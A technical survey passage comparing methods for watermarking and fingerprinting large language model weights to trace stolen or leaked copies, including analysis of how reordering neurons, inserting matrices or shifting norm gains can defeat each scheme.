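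Realignment only partly works in transformers. After the owner has restored the hidden vector, each feed-forward neuron again matches one neuron in the reference model, which the owner can find by cosine similarity. Inside an attention head or a rotated hidden vector, the new coordinates are mixtures of the old ones, so they have no individual matches. DeepEclipse needed an extra layer to produce such mixtures.

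The owner can instead compare the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O, which do not change when the thief inserts a matrix and its inverse between the factors. Tran and colleagues use the Hungarian algorithm to match heads by these products, then estimate the inserted matrices for each matched pair. With rotary encoding, the query-key part of this estimation splits into separate two-coordinate problems.

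The tests used small models whose first attention layer had been retrained, and measured how much the loss rose along the straight line between two versions' weights. Matching only the heads left 62% to 91% of the rise seen without alignment. Aligning inside the heads as well left 7% to 11%. A stolen copy is easier to align than a retrained layer because an exact solution exists.

### Giving each recipient an equivalent copy

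*Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) uses these changes to trace leaks when a company gives its model to many recipients. Each recipient gets weights that compute the same function, and the choice among equivalent weights encodes the recipient's identity. The method requires no training, which matters when a model has tens of billions of weights.

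For each layer and each kind of change, the owner draws 256 candidates at random and keeps the list secret. One byte of the identity picks one candidate. Three kinds of change carry the message in the experiments:

- a permutation of the attention heads and one of the feed-forward neurons, for two bytes per layer;
- factors between 0.1 and 10 on the gains of both norms, for another two bytes;
- random rotations of the query-key pairs, for one byte.

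LLaMA-7B has 32 layers, so the three together hold 160 bytes, or 1,280 bits. A single reordering of 4,096 entries could in principle encode about 43,000 bits. Using so little of this capacity makes the watermark simple to read, because the owner can try every candidate.

To read a byte, the owner applies each of the 256 candidates to the original matrix and picks the one whose result has the smallest squared distance from the suspect's matrix. If several changes overlap, the owner undoes them in the order of insertion. Finally, the owner compares the recovered bytes with every recipient's identity. A random byte matches with probability 1/256, so 8 matches out of 64 would happen by chance only about once in a hundred million tries.

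The next table gives the percentage of bytes that Fernandez and colleagues read correctly on LLaMA-7B. The main figures come from a fast reader that uses only 100 rows of each matrix, and those in brackets come from the full matrices.

| Carrier | Noise | Rounding to 3 bits | Pruning half the weights | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations | 51.4 (99.6) | 72.0 (100) | 100 | 100 |
| Query-key rotations | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
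| Gain factors | 100 | 98.1 (100) | 100 | 100 |
| All three | 60.8 (99.8) | 70.0 (99.4) | 100 | 100 |

The results are averages over 100 marked models, except for fine-tuning, which was tested on one. The noise had a standard deviation of 1.0. If taken literally, that is many times the size of a typical weight, so the model could hardly have worked afterwards. The mark survives because the 256 random candidates lie far apart, so damage to individual weights causes a misreading only if it adds up in favour of one particular wrong candidate. The full reading takes about 20 minutes, while the fast one takes seconds.

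The copies' predictions differed slightly from the original model's because the weights have only 16 bits each and every change causes some rounding. About 0.2% of predicted tokens differed with one kind of change, and 1.77% differed with all three.

#### Applying fresh changes

A recipient can reorder the neurons just as the owner did, and a single new shuffle erases the bytes stored in the original order.

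Fernandez and colleagues reply that combining several kinds of change makes removal harder, because a recipient who repeats one kind leaves the others in place and does not know the order in which the owner applied them. But he can apply every kind, and he does not need to know the order. He can shuffle the heads and neurons, rotate every query-key pair by a random angle and move all the gains into the neighbouring matrices. The last step gives every recipient's copy the same gains, so the gains no longer carry information. By the paper's timings, inserting one change of each kind takes about 14 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter model and under three minutes for the 70-billion one, on ordinary processors.

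Even the partial defence may be weaker than it seems. The watermark reader compares matrices entry by entry, so a new shuffle can also disrupt its reading of the surviving factors until the owner realigns the model.

The paper concedes that, against a malicious user who knows the method, the owner can establish that the model is an unauthorized copy but not who leaked it. Fernandez repeats this limitation in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*. The scheme is therefore useful against recipients who fine-tune or compress a model and pass it on without thinking about watermarks.

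The watermark does offer some protection against careless collusion. Recipients who average their copies will usually get a broken model, because the neurons do not line up. If they realign the copies first, the weights become nearly identical, which removes the identities before any averaging.

### A watermark tied to an invariant

*Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, from Lenovo Research, changes a few rows of the embedding table so that they satisfy equations built from a quantity that the thief's edits should not change. Insertion needs no training and works as follows.

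1. Choose t reference tokens. For each, compute a list of d numbers from its embedding and the first layer's query and key matrices, where d is the length of the hidden vector. Shuffle each list with a secret permutation and stack the lists into a matrix A.
2. Choose other tokens to carry the mark, 50 in the experiments. Shuffle each one's embedding row with its own secret permutation and treat the last t entries as unknowns.
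3. Solve the t equations A m = 0, where m is the shuffled row. The shuffles in step 1 serve to keep the solution stable.
4. Divide the solved entries by a scale factor, undo the shuffle and put the row back.

If the only reference list is (2, 1, 4), a shuffled row (3, 2, x) has to satisfy 6 + 2 + 4x = 0, so x is −2. With a scale factor of 1,000, the owner stores −0.002.

The reader recomputes A from the suspect model, shuffles each marked row with the true key, multiplies the last t entries by the scale factor and measures how close A m is to zero. It repeats this with many random shuffles. A row passes if the true key's result is among, for example, the smallest 20%. The mark counts as present if at least 30 of the 50 rows pass.

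#### How invariant is it?

The printed formula for step 1, e W_Q (e W_K)ᵀ, gives a single number for a token with embedding e, but the algorithm needs d numbers. The list e W_Q W_Kᵀ would fit. Inserting a matrix between W_Q and W_K doesn't change this list, and reordering the hidden vector reorders the list's entries in the same way as the entries of each embedding row. When the watermark reader realigns the embedding table with the original, it would also have to reorder the list, a step the published algorithm omits.

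The paper's comparison table lists the scheme as resistant to permutation, scaling and invertible matrices, but the paper gives no measurements for any of the three. The claim is supported only by an algebraic argument, which does not cover two changes that current models allow.

The first is shifting gains. The paper's scaling attack uses one factor for a whole matrix. In an RMSNorm model such as Llama, a thief can multiply each gain by a different factor and divide the matching rows of W_Q and W_K by the same factor, which changes the list. The owner could prevent this by moving the gains into the matrices before computing anything.

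Rotating the hidden vector is more disruptive because every column of the embedding table becomes a mixture of the old columns, so matching them one by one fails. The owner still has the original table, which has far more rows than columns, and could solve for the rotation by least squares. This would add a new step to the watermark reader.

The scale factor could also make the true key rank among the smallest 20% even when A comes from an unrelated model, if the weights behave roughly like random numbers. With the true key, the reader multiplies by 1,000 the entries that the owner had divided by 1,000, whereas with a random shuffle it multiplies ordinary entries by 1,000, which tends to give a much larger result. The reader would then be detecting unusually small numbers in secret positions, which could still be evidence of a mark, but the invariant would contribute little to it. Running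 the reader with a deliberately wrong A would show whether this is happening.

The same table lists the scheme of Fernandez and colleagues as vulnerable to permutation but resistant to scaling and invertible matrices. This overstates its resistance, since new changes of each kind erase the bytes it carries.

#### Keys and noise for many users

In the multi-user version, each recipient's copy has different marked tokens and secret permutations. Recipients could compare their copies to find the rows that differ and damage them, so the owner hides the marked rows by adding noise to the unmarked ones. This noise has to differ between copies to mislead recipients who compare them. To add it, the owner multiplies the embedding table by a secret orthogonal matrix, sets some randomly chosen entries to plus or minus the table's standard deviation, and reverses the multiplication. This spreads each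 change across its whole row and keeps the row's length about the same. The owner inserts the mark under the same secret rotation.

In the test, one to eight recipients averaged their weights, and the researchers tried each recipient's key on the result. On Llama3-8B with t = 5 and a scale factor of 1,000, they could detect up to eight colluders, but fewer with other settings. The paper also describes colluders who splice their models together or take the median of each weight, but the researchers tested only averaging.

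#### Measured robustness

The researchers read the mark every time from all three unattacked models, Gemma-2B, Phi3-4B and Llama3-8B. They then fine-tuned each model for five passes over 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 examples. The table shows the percentage of marked rows that still ranked in the best 20%. Each cell has two figures, the first for marks of 10 entries and the second for marks of 20.

| Model | Version | 10,000 examples | 50,000 | 100,000 |
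|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | single-user | 100 / 100 | 96 / 92 | 78 / 76 |
| Gemma-2B | multi-user | 100 / 64 | 94 / 76 | 76 / 82 |
| Phi3-4B | single-user | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 84 |
| Phi3-4B | multi-user | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 80 |
| Llama3-8B | single-user | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 76 |
| Llama3-8B | multi-user | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 82 |

Even the lowest figure, 64%, means 32 of 50 rows matched, which is enough to pass. If the figures in each cell follow the order in the text, the longer mark held up worse on the two larger models, although the paper concludes that length usually helps. With 100,000 users, the calculated chance that any wrong user's key passes is 0.007%, assuming the 50 rows pass or fail independently.

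Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits left detection at 100%, except for the multi-user mark on Gemma-2B at 4 bits, where it fell to 84%. Detection stayed close to 100% after pruning 10% of the weights. Pruning more than 30% sharply reduced accuracy, so a thief would gain little by doing so.

Unlike an equivalent copy, this mark changes the model's function, because the altered tokens have new embeddings. On Llama3-8B, the single-user mark barely changed the average over ten benchmarks, from 65.56 to 65.58. The multi-user noise had a larger effect on Gemma-2B. In one setting, the model's score on a pronoun-reference test rose from 0.96 to 28.85, an improvement but also a clear change in behaviour.

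The threat model assumes that the thief does not have the unmarked weights, but anyone can download the original versions of the three models tested. If an owner marks a fine-tuned version of a public model, a thief could replace any embedding row that changed unusually with the public version, much as the attacker in the *MeMark* tests restored old weights.

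## Fingerprints computed from quantities the changes leave alone

An owner has to embed a watermark before releasing the model. Many language models are already public without one, and anyone can download such a model, train it a little further and release it under a new name. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites Llama3-V, which it describes as a repackaged version of the public model MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. For cases like this, owners have turned to fingerprints, which are quantities computed from the model without changing it. Fingerprints therefore work on models that have already been released and cannot reduce their accuracy. If the suspect model is public too, the owner can get white-box access by downloading it.

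Raw weights make a poor fingerprint because a thief can change them without changing the model's function. The owner needs numbers that these changes don't affect, and can compute some from a transformer's attention block.

### Two products that do not change

The matrices that a thief can insert in an attention head, P between queries and keys and T between values and outputs, cancel when the owner multiplies the altered weights together:

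(W_Q P)(W_K (Pᵀ)⁻¹)ᵀ = W_Q P P⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ
(W_V T)(T⁻¹ W_O) = W_V W_O

For a layer with several heads, the owner joins the heads' matrices, so each product becomes a sum over the heads and does not depend on their order.

The products still depend on the order of the hidden vector. If the thief reorders it with a permutation matrix Π, W_Q becomes Π W_Q and W_K becomes Π W_K, so the product X = W_Q W_Kᵀ becomes Π X Πᵀ. The owner can remove this dependence by keeping only the singular values of X, which measure how far the matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. Any matrix can be written as X = U Σ Vᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal (rotations, possibly with a reflection) and Σ holds the singular values on its diagonal. Then

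Π X Πᵀ = (Π U) Σ (Π V)ᵀ.

Π U and Π V are still orthogonal, so Σ is unchanged. This holds for any orthogonal Π, including a rotation of the whole hidden vector.

Suppose an attention head has a single coordinate, with query weights (1, 2) and key weights (3, −1). Their product has rows (3, −1) and (6, −2), and its one nonzero singular value is √5 × √10, or about 7.07. Multiplying the query weights by 4 and dividing the key weights by 4 does not change the product. Swapping the two entries of the hidden vector changes the rows to (−2, 6) and (−1, 3), but the singular value is still about 7.07.

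### HuRef

This line of work starts with HuRef (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The simpler of its two versions compares two models' weights by cosine similarity, and reordering defeats it. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) reordered the hidden vector of Llama-3.1-8B, and the similarity between the original and the reordered copy fell to 0.04.

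The second version places the products between token embeddings. If E holds the embeddings of some chosen tokens, one of its terms is

E W_Q W_Kᵀ Eᵀ,

and HuRef uses similar terms for the value and output weights and for the feed-forward weights. Reordering the hidden vector reorders the columns of E and the rows of the weight matrices together, so the result stays the same. The owner compares these terms by cosine similarity, and HuRef can also turn them into an image for people to compare by eye.

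Tang and colleagues reran this version with 4,096 rare tokens and the last two layers of each model. It scored 1.0000 after every kind of reordering they tried. With a threshold of 0.5, it recognized 93.9% of 98 related pairs and raised no false alarms on 672 unrelated ones. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that HuRef identified the right base model for all 48 derived models from six families. That task is easier, though, because the right base model can have a low score as long as it scores higher than the other candidates.

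HuRef's main weakness is that someone has to choose the tokens. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) simulated a dishonest owner of Llama2-7B trying to claim the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B. A genetic algorithm searched for tokens that made the two models look alike, and after 100 rounds it had raised their similarity from 28% to 95% without changing either model. Fixing the token list before a dispute would prevent this.

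### GhostSpec and SELF

Two later methods avoid chosen inputs by reading only the weights. GhostSpec, which Wang and colleagues first released in November 2025, computes the singular values of both products in every layer. It keeps the largest ones, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and compares two layers by the mean squared difference between their lists. It then pairs the layers of the two models in order, with a small penalty for each layer it skips. A formula converts the average difference into a similarity score, and GhostSpec treats models that score above 0.85 as related. An exact copy scores 0.9761, the highest value the formula allows. A lighter variant compares only how the average singular value changes from layer to layer.

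The test set had 55 pairs built around Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, including fine-tuned, pruned, merged and enlarged models. The F1 score, which combines missed relatives and false alarms, was 0.9867, equivalent to one mistake. Wang and colleagues had chosen the threshold that worked best on those same pairs, so their later test with the threshold fixed is fairer. In that test, which made 12 new comparisons with models of about 3 and 32 billion parameters, neither variant made a mistake, though the lighter one scored an unrelated model at 0.6097, just below the threshold of 0.61.

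GhostSpec still gave Llama-2-7B the full score of 0.9761 after random rotations and scale factors were applied inside the attention heads. In another test, a version that took singular values of the separate weight matrices fell to 0.2585 on an altered copy, while GhostSpec again scored 0.9761, which is good evidence for multiplying the matrices before taking singular values. The permutation test is weaker evidence of robustness because it shuffled feed-forward neurons, which GhostSpec does not use.

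SELF (Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) uses only the query and key weights of the first eight layers. From each layer, it takes the 256 largest singular values of W_Q W_Kᵀ and the 256 largest eigenvalues of W_Qᵀ W_K. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a square matrix stretches the directions it does not turn. Inserting P turns W_Qᵀ W_K into Pᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K)(Pᵀ)⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. In the example above, W_Qᵀ W_K is the single number 1×3 + 2×(−1) = 1. SELF divides each list by its length, and the resulting fingerprint has 4,096 numbers for any model. It counts two models as related if the absolute differences between their fingerprints add up to less than 24.

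The researchers tested both kinds of edit on OPT-1.3B, an older model without rotary encoding. Reordering the whole hidden vector moved the fingerprint by 0.0049, and inserting random matrices in all eight layers moved it by 0.0259. Both shifts are tiny compared with the limit of 24 and probably come from rounding.

Ordinary changes such as further training and pruning can bring a model close to SELF's threshold of 24. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which was trained much further on code, was 21.0 from its parent, and a version of Llama2-7B pruned to 1.3 billion parameters was 23.3 from the original. Unrelated models were at least 34.5 from the two main targets, Llama2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. On LeafBench, a collection of 65 models from seven base models, SELF was right 99.6% of the time, compared with 98.3% for HuRef. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold partly because it gave the best accuracy on LeafBench,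 so the 99.6% is slightly inflated.

### Recovering the reordering itself

Zhang and Goldstein's MDIR method, first released in August 2025, works out the order of the hidden vector instead of discarding it (*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, 2026).

1. Take the embedding tables E and E′ of the two models and keep the tokens that both vocabularies contain.
2. Find the orthogonal matrix Ũ that best maps one table onto the other. A standard factorization of E′ᵀ E gives it directly.
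3. Find the permutation matrix P closest to Ũ by solving an assignment problem. The trace c = Tr(P Ũᵀ) measures the fit, and equals n for a perfect match of n entries.
4. Compute a p-value, the probability of so good a fit by chance: p = n! × exp(−c²/2).

The factor n! corrects for choosing the best of n! permutations. With 896 entries, the p-value is informative only if c exceeds about 102. If the embeddings are inconclusive, MDIR uses Ũ to compare the attention and feed-forward weights.

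On LeafBench, MDIR classified every pair correctly, and any threshold between 0.001 and 10^−125,105 would have given the same classifications. HuRef scored 99.2% in that experiment but 98.3% in the SELF experiment, so the two evaluations must differ. The small gap between MDIR and SELF is therefore not evidence that either is better.

Zhang and Goldstein prove that reordering the embeddings and multiplying them all by one positive number cannot change the trace, but they did not test this experimentally. They did test replacement, discarding the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B and training new ones from scratch with a different vocabulary. MDIR found no significant match after 1.64 billion tokens of training, but it matched 828 of the 896 entries correctly after 3.28 billion and all of them by 4.82 billion. The other weights had evidently forced the new embeddings into the old coordinates.

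The p-values in this experiment get as small as 10^−20,806. I would not take such exponents literally, because the formula is an approximation for large n that leaves out a constant.

 The null hypothesis also matters. A small p-value rules out coincidence between independently initialized models, but not every innocent explanation.

### Comparing activity instead of weights

The other two methods run both models on the same texts and compare their internal activity. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, January 2026) borrows a technique from brain imaging. It records the output of a transformer block on ten short texts and uses independent component analysis, a way of separating mixed signals, to find 64 groups of neurons that tend to be active together. It tracks each group's average activity from token to token, then computes the rank correlation between every group in one model and every group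 in the other. It averages these correlations over the texts and reports the highest. Liu and colleagues treat a correlation above 0.5 as strong, but they give no overall error rates. Taking the highest of 4,096 correlations also makes it more likely that unrelated models will score high by chance.

Reordered copies of three models scored between 0.997 and 0.999, and copies that were also rescaled scored between 0.983 and 1.000. The paper argues that reordering cannot change which neurons are active together, but gives no formal proof.

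TrFP, the method of Tang and colleagues, follows the hidden vector of a text's last token through the layers. At each layer it records three numbers:

- the length of the change the layer makes, divided by the length of the vector it receives;
- the difference between that ratio and the previous layer's;
- the distance between the current vector and the initial one.

The owner does this for 200 private texts, subtracts each layer's average over the texts and puts the three numbers on a common scale. To compare two models, the owner matches their layers by relative depth and averages the cosine similarities of these triples. A score of 0.5 or more means the models are related.

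The researchers prove that TrFP survives reordering of the feed-forward neurons, the attention coordinates and the hidden vector. The first two do not affect a layer's output, and the third does not affect vector lengths. They also tested each reordering separately and all three together on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the average score never fell below 0.996. On the 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs described above, TrFP made no mistakes and did better than HuRef.

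The owner's texts need to stay private. When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned two models to evade TrFP, the similarity fell towards −1 on the attacker's own texts but stayed above 0.5 on the owner's. An owner who reveals the texts in one dispute should therefore use new ones in the next. A dishonest owner could also search for texts that favour a false claim, as with HuRef, and nobody has tested TrFP against that.

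| Method | What it reads | Changes it provably survives | Changes in the tests | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef (second version) | embeddings, attention and feed-forward weights | reordering; matrices inserted in attention | reordering, fine-tuning, pruning, merging | both models' weights and an agreed token list |
| GhostSpec | attention weights in all layers | matrices inserted in attention; reordering or rotating the hidden vector | rotation and scaling inside heads, fine-tuning, pruning, merging, added layers | suspect's weights and stored singular values |
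| SELF | query and key weights in eight layers | matrices inserted in attention; reordering or rotating the hidden vector | both kinds of edit on OPT-1.3B, fine-tuning, pruning, merging | suspect's weights and 4,096 stored numbers |
| MDIR | embeddings, then other weights | reordering and uniform scaling of the embeddings | noise, new vocabulary, pruning, added layers | both models' weights |
| FNF | block outputs on ten texts | no formal proof | reordering, rescaling, fine-tuning, pruning, merging, added layers | ability to run both models |
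| TrFP | lengths of hidden vectors and their changes on 200 texts | reordering | reordering, fine-tuning, pruning, merging | ability to run the suspect, private texts and a stored fingerprint |

### Edits the guarantees miss

The proofs for GhostSpec and SELF cover the edits their designers considered, which do not include shifting gains. In the earlier example, doubling the first gain and halving the matching weights changes the query weights to (0.5, 2) and the key weights to (1.5, −1), and the singular value drops from 7.07 to 3.72. Both methods normalize their lists of singular values, but this only removes a factor common to the whole list, and changing the gains can scale different directions by different amounts. The watermark of Fernandez and colleagues makes this same edit, so it could alter the owner's own fingerprint. Moving the gains into the weights before computing the fingerprint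 prevents this.

Layer normalization creates another gap, because the entries of the normalized vector sum to zero before the gains are applied. Once the gains are folded into the weights, a thief can add the same number to every entry in a column of W_Q. This changes the product but not the queries, apart from a constant that the biases can absorb. OPT-1.3B, the model in SELF's permutation test, uses this kind of normalization. Subtracting each column's mean would close the gap.

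Rotary encoding doesn't cause this problem, because it limits which matrices P the thief can insert, and all the permitted ones still cancel. But some models also normalize each query and key, which lets a thief multiply each head's query weights by its own positive factor. The product is a sum over heads, so unequal factors change its singular values. The owner of such a model would first have to bring every head to a standard scale.

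Head sizes matter mainly when several query heads share a key head, because W_Q and W_K then have different widths and their product is undefined. Zhang and colleagues solve this by repeating the shared key weights once for each query head. Padding a head with zero weights does not change the product.

#### Inserted heads, neurons and layers

No reported test of the six methods includes the exact dummy-neuron attacks of Yan and colleagues. Dummy neurons in a feed-forward block should not affect GhostSpec or SELF, which use only attention weights, or FNF and TrFP, which use a block's output.

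Dummy attention heads are more dangerous. If a head's output weights are zero, its query and key weights can take any value without changing the model's output, yet they still enter the sum W_Q W_Kᵀ. A thief could avoid the conspicuous zeros by adding two identical heads with opposite output weights, which cancel like the neurons in a clique. Large query and key weights in these heads could dominate the singular values that SELF uses. GhostSpec would keep the half of its evidence that comes from W_V W_O, because the dummy heads cancel there. Nobody has tried this attack, and it would leave the model with an unusual number of heads.

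A thief can also insert a layer with zero output weights, which passes the hidden vector on unchanged. SELF compares layers by number, so one such layer at the front would shift every comparison by one place. GhostSpec's alignment can skip inserted layers, and its tests include a 40-layer model derived from the 32-layer Llama-2-7B. MDIR handles added layers best, and correctly showed that SOLAR-10.7B joins the first 24 layers of Mistral-7B to the last 24. FNF scored SOLAR-10.7B and Mistral-7B at 0.57, just above its limit. TrFP matches layers by relative depth, so several inserted layers at one end could misalign its comparisons.

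Narrower models are less of a problem. GhostSpec scored two pruned descendants of Llama-2-7B, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, at 0.89 and 0.90, and TrFP scored all its pruned models at 0.88 or more.

The activity methods withstand most of these attacks because an edit that leaves a block's output unchanged cannot affect them. They do, however, depend on the coordinates of the hidden vector. Rotating this vector preserves its length, so TrFP would still work, but the rotation would break up FNF's groups of neurons. MDIR would also find no permutation in its first step. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some combinations of edits might escape their method. An owner could still notice that a single rotation maps one embedding table almost exactly onto the other, which would not happen with two independently trained tables.

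### Further training and shared training data

CodeLlama-7B and Llemma-7B are useful for testing whether a fingerprint survives heavy training, because their developers trained them from Llama-2-7B on about 500 and 700 billion more tokens. HuRef, the oldest of the four methods compared here, missed both in the experiments of Tang and colleagues, with scores of about 0.02. TrFP detected both, with scores above 0.99. SELF also detected both, at a distance of about 12.7, well inside its limit of 24, and GhostSpec detected Llemma with a score of 0.95.

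False alarms are the greater worry for methods that read a model's activity, because models trained on similar text may represent it in similar ways. REEF, an earlier method, compares hidden vectors with a standard similarity measure. In tests by Tang and colleagues, it classified all 672 pairs of unrelated models as related. Part of the problem was statistical. With 200 samples of 8,192 random numbers each, the measure gave two unrelated sets a similarity of 0.976, while a corrected version gave 0.001. But even the corrected measure gave seven unrelated language models similarities between 0.61 and 0.80. Untrained models with the same architectures averaged only 0.46, so training had made the models more alike.

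TrFP separated the unrelated models in its tests, with an average score of 0.25, but those tests did not isolate the effect of shared data. FNF's results are less reassuring because Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, two sizes from one developer, scored 0.54, close to the 0.57 for SOLAR and the Mistral model it was built from. Liu and colleagues count this as correctly recognizing a family, but an ownership claim needs to distinguish copied weights from a common training recipe.

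In the most direct test, Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, using two random seeds and two datasets. Models with the same seed had matching embeddings even when their training data differed, while models with different seeds showed no significant match even when trained on the same data. Shared data therefore did not cause false alarms for MDIR, but a shared seed could. If two teams used the same software, model shape and default seed, their models would start from identical weights, and MDIR would flag the models as related although neither team had copied the other.

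### What only a message can show

A fingerprint cannot identify which recipient leaked a model if all recipients received equivalent copies. These fingerprints are designed to stay the same when neurons are reordered or matrices are inserted, so copies that differ only in those ways have the same fingerprint. A watermark can carry a different message for each recipient, which identifies the source of a leak if the thief has not erased it.

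Fingerprints also have trouble distinguishing closely related models. Wang and colleagues used GhostSpec to examine the disputed origin of Pangu-Pro-MoE and found it most similar to both Qwen2.5-14B and a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B. They call this a potential connection that needs further evidence. Similarly, MDIR can show that three models are related but not which two are closest. The same problem arises when two companies fine-tune one public model, and a watermark that carries a private message helps in that case.
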